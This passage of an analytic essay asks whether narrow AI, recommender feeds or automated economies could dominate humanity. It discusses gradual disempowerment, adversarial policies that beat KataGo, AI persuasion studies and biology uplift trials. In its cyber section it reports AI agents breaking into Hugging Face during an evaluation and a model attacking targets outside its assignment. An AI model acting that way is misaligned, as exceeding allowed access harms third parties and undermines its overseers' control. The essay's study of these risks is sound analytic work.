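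Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reproduces a press release that compares this shift to at least three years of ordinary change in the United States. The effect sounds large in that comparison mainly because these feelings normally change slowly. If a hostile feed lowered a person's warmth by two points every ten days, someone who began in the middle of the scale would reach zero in about eight months. Many people have used social media for over a decade without anything like that happening, so the effect must fade or level off.

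In 2023, economists ran a longer experiment on X, which *Nature* published in 2026. They assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either the ranked feed or one sorted by time for seven weeks. Switching to the ranked feed moved people's views in a conservative direction, for example by making them about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. It had no significant effect on polarisation or on which party people identified with.

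People who switched the ranking off did not move back. They kept following the conservative activists that the ranked feed had led them to follow. A feed's effects can therefore persist after people stop using it, at least for a few weeks. But anyone can unfollow an account, so this is far from losing control of politics.

All of these effects are far too small to start a war. But the experiments don't rule one out, because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. A politician who discovers that insults spread well will use them whether or not the participants see fewer. If feeds mainly affect politics by changing how politicians and journalists behave, the experiments would miss most of the effect. Comparing whole countries might detect it. Measures of democracy have fallen in many countries since social media became common, but too many other things changed at the same time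 to show that feeds were responsible.

### Who controls a recommender system?

Even a feed with enormous influence on politics would not dominate people if they could turn it off. They can, at least technically. In the experiments, Meta switched off its ranking for thousands of users, and Piccardi's group rearranged X's feed from outside the company. In June 2020 the Indian government banned TikTok, which had about 200 million users in the country, and the app could not prevent it.

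However, Instagram introduced a very similar feed of short videos in India within about a week, and YouTube followed a few months later. Banning one company's recommender system is much easier than getting rid of that kind of product, because the demand from users and advertisers that made it profitable remains.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver objects to talking about the algorithm as if it were a separate power. Crooked Timber's *“The Algorithm” is the only critique of “The Algorithm” that “The Algorithm” can produce* quotes him as saying, "The Facebook algorithm doesn't exist; Facebook exists". On this view, "the algorithm" is a way of talking about a company's decisions. That seems correct for the weights in the formula above, which people chose and could change in an afternoon. But competition may limit their freedom to change them. If a calmer feed held people's attention for less time,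 a company that adopted one would lose advertising to its competitors.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives competition a larger role and asks why the economy, culture and the state serve human interests as well as they do. People control them partly by voting, choosing what to buy and complaining. But the paper argues that institutions also behave well because they need people. Employers need staff, shops need customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can fill these roles, people's refusal to cooperate does less harm to institutions, and institutions lose one reason to treat people well.

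In the economy, people would first lose wages and then influence as consumers. In culture, AI systems would produce more of the news and entertainment and provide more of people's companionship. Ideas that hurt the people who hold them have tended to die out or at least meet resistance, but ideas that spread among machines would face less of this pressure.

To explain how AI could affect the state, Kulveit and colleagues compare it to countries that live on oil. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes often becomes less accountable to its citizens. Co-author David Duvenaud has argued elsewhere that liberal democracy is a historical exception that arose because states with educated, free citizens were richer and stronger in war. If machines did the work and the fighting, governments would no longer have this reason to look after their people.

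Losses in one area can speed up losses in the others. For example, a government might collect $80 billion a year from wages and household spending and $20 billion from companies and their owners.

1. An insurer replaces its claims staff with software and lowers its prices. Other insurers have to do the same or lose their customers, and the pattern repeats in other industries.
2. Wages fall by half. Households now pay $40 billion in tax, but profits have soared and companies pay $80 billion. The government has 20% more money than before, while the share that comes from households has fallen from 80% to a third.
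3. Losing the AI companies would now cost the government more than angering households. It relaxes its rules on automation.
4. Newspapers that people used to pay for close, and voters get most of their information about the new rules from AI systems that the same companies run.
5. The police and the army replace staff with machines. Protesters can no longer hope that officers will refuse to act against them, so the government has less reason to reverse course, and automation continues.

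Nobody in this example wants to harm people, and no single machine has to be smarter than a person. Each decision is sensible for whoever makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. It concludes that, because no single system causes the harm, much of the risk management would have to happen after companies release their systems, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

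People could starve in a rich, automated economy because markets respond to what people can pay for, not to what they need. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although the economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below its recent average. Wartime spending had pushed up prices, and farm labourers could no longer afford rice. Other researchers think the shortage was larger, but few dispute that many people died because they could no longer afford food. Sen also argued that no famine has taken place in a functioning democracy with a free press, because such governments have to respond. That supports Kulveit's point about consent, since Bengal's colonial rulers did not depend on the votes of the people who starved.

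### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Institutions often look after people they don't need. Most rich countries support retired people who will never work again. Norway became wealthy from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Defenders of the theory can answer that retired people vote and have working relatives, and that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. These answers are reasonable, but they show that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. If people lost their economic importance, they would be at greater risk of losing influence, but that loss would not be certain.

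People could also live on income from shares or government payments instead of wages. Duvenaud replies that if everyone depended on a payment from the state, politics would become a fight between groups over a fixed amount of money. Shares also depend on the state, because they are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership. But if a few thousand families owned and controlled all the machines, those families would be the dominant power. This would be a disaster for everyone else, but people would still rule. For the technology itself to dominate, even the owners would have to be unable to change direction, perhaps because any who tried would lose everything to competitors.

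A third objection is that people would revolt before things went too far. In an online exchange with dasil003, Duvenaud accepted that an early enough revolution might reverse the trend, "at least temporarily and locally", and that an entirely self-sustaining machine economy would take extra time to build. But he thinks revolutions would become harder as better machine alternatives to people became available. Past revolutions often succeeded when soldiers changed sides, and a government with automated forces would not face that danger.

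*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that many smaller disruptions could build up into a catastrophe. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious problem for the theory because advanced chips depend on thousands of suppliers in many countries, and mass unemployment, strikes or the collapse of a few governments could halt production for years. People would then become necessary again. The scenario works only if people are replaced quickly enough to keep ahead of unrest, or gently enough not to cause much.

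Other follow-up work has tried to make the idea more precise. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, develops the comparison with oil states and suggests ways to keep people economically valuable, such as building AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Duvenaud, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning exchanges in which the model might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed their relationships.

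Users gave better ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its model to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse, much like a feed that rewards replies. But the study measured what could happen to individuals during conversations, and it doesn't show that institutions need people less. The central claim is still mostly untested, because nobody has seen an economy in which machines replaced most workers.

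### Can narrow systems replace everyone?

None of the decisions in the insurance example requires a generally intelligent machine. A claims program only has to handle claims. Enough narrow systems, each with its own job, might seem able to replace everybody.

Eric Drexler, who described the grey goo problem, later developed a version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He suggests thinking of very advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating text, designing circuits or running a warehouse, rather than as the single mind pursuing its own goals that people usually imagine. Research and development also consists of tasks, so services can automate it too. Once they can develop new services on demand, the collection can eventually do any job that people want done. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

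Services that develop other services are so important because they can let a collection of services learn unfamiliar tasks without people. For example, a hospital could use separate programs to read scans, schedule operations, check prescriptions and write letters, but none of them would be trained to deal with a new disease. Somebody would have to recognise the problem, decide what to measure, collect data and build a new program. The hospital would still need people's general intelligence for this work unless other services could do it.

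One objection is that a collection like this is itself general intelligence, because the definition used for the first question concerns what a system can learn and do, however many programs it contains. Drexler agrees. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (January 2019), he writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". He avoids the term AGI because people take it to mean a single agent. In a talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described agents as products that the technology can supply and said that the technology as a whole is not an agent.

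In CAIS, every service might fail a test of general intelligence while the whole collection could do anything a person can. CAIS therefore shows that general intelligence could be spread across many systems, not that machines could replace people everywhere without it. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI showed that AI systems already help to build other AI systems, but people still choose most of the important research directions.

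Being spread out makes a collection of systems less dangerous in one way, because it has no plan to take over and people can replace one service without confronting all the others. But people might not recognise when they had lost control, because there is no single machine to switch off and no single developer to regulate.

### How much replacement is enough?

People could lose most of their influence before machines replaced all of them. Suppose narrow systems did 95% of the work and people did the rest, including every unfamiliar task. That 5% would be essential, so the people who did it would have a lot of bargaining power. But institutions would need to satisfy only that small group.

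Workers can lose a strike even when their work is essential. In 1981 more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally, and President Reagan dismissed them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had refused to strike kept a reduced service running until the government had trained replacements. The government won because other people could do the job. An economy that needed only a few people could also replace those who refused to work, as long as enough others were willing and able to learn their jobs.

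This is the strongest argument that gradual disempowerment doesn't require machines with general intelligence. Narrow systems could take away most people's bargaining power, and a small number of workers could supply whatever abilities the machines lacked. But those workers could shut the system down if they all refused to work, and whoever directed them would have a great deal of power. This would be some people dominating the rest with the help of machines, rather than technology dominating humanity, unless competition had left nobody able to direct anything.

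Institutions might also replace people with machines that do the job badly. In *Slopworld 2035*, a story with a detailed analysis, people lose power to AI that is less intelligent than they are, because of hype, overconfidence and greed. Managers believe the machines are good enough, dismiss the experts and eventually lose the ability to notice mistakes. *Slopworld 2035* calls this outcome very unlikely, and that is mostly right, because a company that replaces competent staff with poor software normally loses customers to one that doesn't. A business that gave all its freelance work to the best system on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 would soon have noticed the problem, because most of the results would have been unacceptable. The danger is greater where results take years to appear or customers have no alternative, as in schools and government offices.

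### Corporations and markets without people

People sometimes call corporations and markets slow artificial intelligences because they process information and pursue aims that no individual chose. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* instead describes language models as the latest in a line of inventions that let people learn from one another, and predicts that their effects will differ from those of a hypothetical AGI. Past inventions of this kind also transformed societies, for good and ill.

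Corporations and markets show that a system can shape people's lives without having a mind. They are weaker evidence that such a system could dominate humanity, because they have always depended on people. Automation could remove that dependence, and if machines traded mainly with other machines, there would be less incentive to produce food.

The four questions about dominance give these answers for the systems in this section:

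| | Gains resources | Keeps going without people | Withstands countermeasures | Holds its position as conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | Yes, mainly attention and advertising money | No | No, though a competitor may replace it | Yes, because engineers update it |
| World market | Yes | No | Partly, because countries find it very costly to leave | Yes, because people adapt it |
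| Mostly automated economy (hypothetical) | Yes | No | Only while essential workers don't all refuse | Yes, while people solve new problems |
| Fully automated economy (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it can learn new tasks |

The first three depend on people, so none is prepotent. Everyone could stop using recommender systems tomorrow and lose little besides convenience and entertainment. Many people would die if the world market were abandoned, since most countries import food, fuel or medicine, but people could still limit the market and change its rules.

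The main difficulty is getting countries to keep to an agreement. Suppose a limit on automation would work only if 50 countries all kept to it, and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them would comply is about 8%. But a country can adopt some protections without the others, such as taxing automated companies, keeping people in charge of its courts and police, or guaranteeing its citizens an income. These measures may make it poorer than its neighbours, but even a country much poorer than a fully automated economy could be richer than any country today.

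Only the last row of the table describes a system that could keep people out of power without their help. It would have to run power stations, mine metals, make chips and repair its own machines, even after failures that nobody foresaw. That requires general intelligence somewhere in the system, and physical skills well beyond those of today's robots. Until machines have both, enough people acting together could stop them by refusing to do this work.

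## Systems that are superhuman in one domain

An automated economy would need general intelligence partly because its machines would fail in unforeseen ways. A system with extraordinary ability in one dangerous field might not need general intelligence if that ability could defeat every response people tried. The most thorough evidence on how well such narrow ability holds up against determined opponents comes from the board game Go.

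In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, is far stronger than any human professional. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move.

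### How a poor player beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. Strong Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's parameters.

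The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a better attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network gives badly wrong estimates of whether groups of this shape are safe. For most of the game it typically put its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often didn't drop until one move before it lost the ring.

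This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. But the adversary was bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it twice, according to the project's game records, *Human games*.

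People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, is a strong amateur, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest opponent available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

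Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability. Let u(A, B) be player A's average score against player B, counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let v be the average score that perfect play guarantees. A's exploitability is

v − min u(A, B),

where the minimum covers every possible opponent B. If the players draw lots to decide who goes first, v is 0.5. KataGo scored 0.027 against the adversary, so its exploitability was at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. Its results against ordinary opponents gave no hint of this. If rings decided only one ordinary game in 10,000, the flaw would cost KataGo almost nothing until somebody started making rings on purpose.

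### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

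Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' extended training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network, which detects local patterns, with a transformer, in case the network's design was the cause. New adversaries beat all three, as the table shows. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

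| Defended program | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The original adversary had won 82% of games at a million visits, but the defences made attackers work harder for lower win rates. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. But what the program learned from one ring carried over poorly to the next, although people hardly notice the difference between them. After training with less than 5% as much computation, an adversary that had played no part in the contest beat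 the final program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

Nobody has yet shown that a Go program can withstand every new attack of this kind. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a more general way to find weaknesses in programs that interact with other agents, but it doesn't offer a fix for KataGo. The method is also faster because it doesn't require training an opponent.

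### What Go shows about narrow systems

KataGo trained almost entirely against itself, so both sides had the same weakness and neither learned to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues think this kind of training is a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the network's design did not remove it. A beginner who loses a ring of stones can ask what went wrong and avoid it next time, whereas KataGo needed many new training games and still failed against variations of the attack. This supports the argument that a technology needs something like general intelligence to withstand people who keep changing their tactics.

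Evidence from one game has limits. Wang and colleagues warn that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and other training methods might produce more robust systems. The researchers could play as many practice games as their computing resources allowed against a program that never changed. People trying to stop a dangerous technology might have only a few attempts, and its owners could repair it in between. On the other hand, the adversary had to follow the rules of Go, while people facing a real machine could switch off its electricity.

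The adversary that beat KataGo was a narrower system, with hardly any skill beyond one trick, and it won because KataGo had a flaw that nobody had noticed. Society also has flaws, such as insecure software, so a narrow system might defeat people in the same way.

### Cyber operations

Hacking is the clearest example of a narrow skill that could bring wider resources, because each break-in can provide more computing power, money or information. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the trend since 2024 had suggested.

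In September, The Next Web reported the institute's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model successfully attacked targets outside its assignment by compromising software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. The increase is worrying, but we can't tell from simulated targets how the model would do against an organisation whose staff notice an attack and respond.

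In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The incident shows that systems with uneven abilities can cause harm, but because the agents were general-purpose models, it doesn't show that narrow systems can dominate humanity.

A narrow attacker could keep finding new flaws in software, much as new adversaries kept beating KataGo. But people can respond in ways that a Go program can't, such as disconnecting a network, restoring old copies of their data, replacing machines or going back to paper for a while. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, spread to millions of computers and was still on many of them a decade later, but this never amounted to control over people. A more capable attacker could do far more damage, especially to hospitals and power grids,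 but it would still depend on computers and electricity that people supply.

### Persuasion

A system that was good enough at persuasion might get people to supply what it lacked. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI model about a non-political topic.

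| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, they were coached by practising against it and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by about four points.

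Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

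The models also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with an AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting change of two points from one short chat is still impressive, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. But the participants were paid, and most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

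This much persuasive ability is much more dangerous when a majority can decide for everyone than when many people each have a veto. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI. If 60% of voters opposed a measure and all of them had such a conversation on the day of a referendum, support would rise from 40% to about 69%, assuming no supporters changed their minds. But if the system had to convince ten people who could each switch it off alone, with an independent 48% chance of convincing each one, it would succeed with all ten only about once in 1,500 attempts. People are also likely to hold firmer views about a machine trying to keep itself running than about most policies. If groups on both sides of an issue used AI, much of the effect might cancel out.

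The study does not show that a narrow system can persuade this well, because it used general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Producing dozens of relevant claims about any topic requires broad knowledge. A system that knew that much about politics, money and human concerns might have few gaps left in its general intelligence.

### Biology

Specialised biological models can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, suggest new proteins and estimate how changes to a protein might affect it. These abilities are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a harmful agent. However, the models only produce designs, so people still have to obtain materials, do careful laboratory work and test whether a design behaves as predicted in a living thing, which it often does not.

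*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with some safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

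The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models got further in most of the tasks, and a later analysis combining all five tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

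Better models and specialised tools have appeared since the trial, so Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real project harder. It tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might gain much more from a tool that designs molecules.

### Who would hold the power?

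Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI with expertise in only one field could cause a disaster, but that losing control of AI would require AGI. It points out that a toddler with a gun can still be deadly. The claim about disasters seems right, though causing one would not give the AI any power over the survivors.

A person could also use a narrow tool to take power. This is more plausible than a tool taking power by itself, because the person supplies the general intelligence. A dictator could adapt to new opponents himself and might need software only for work that once required thousands of loyal people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Software that scans everyone's messages could do much of this work without the risk that staff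 refuse orders.

But a great advantage in one field doesn't guarantee control. The East German government fell in 1989, although few states had ever known so much about their citizens. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it could not keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Persuasive AI might concentrate power more quietly, though people would still hold it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had access to the best models, the companies that make them could decide which positions they argue for. They also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

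For the tool itself to dominate, it would have to pass the four tests that earlier sections applied to replicators and markets:

| | Gains resources | Keeps going without people | Withstands countermeasures | Holds its position as conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No | No | No, even in its own game | No |
| Narrow cyber system (hypothetical) | Yes, computers and money | No | Partly, until people disconnect or replace the machines | Only while it finds new flaws |
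| Narrow persuasion system (hypothetical) | Yes, through the people it convinces | No | Partly, but some people will not listen or agree | Only while it keeps reaching people |
| Biological design tool | No | No | No | No |

A design tool could help someone make an organism that passed more of these tests, such as a mirror bacterium, but the candidate for dominance would be the bacterium, not the tool. The cyber and persuasion systems do better on the tests because they could gain resources outside their own fields, but both would still need people to run power stations and replace broken hardware.

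They could try to get this help by paying or persuading people. A cyber system might steal money and hire engineers, for example. It would then have to judge the engineers' work, keep them from reporting it to the police, replace any who left and deal with governments that froze its accounts. A system that could do all this would no longer be narrow. If a human accomplice did it instead, they could change the system's instructions or shut it down, and would have at least as much power as the system.
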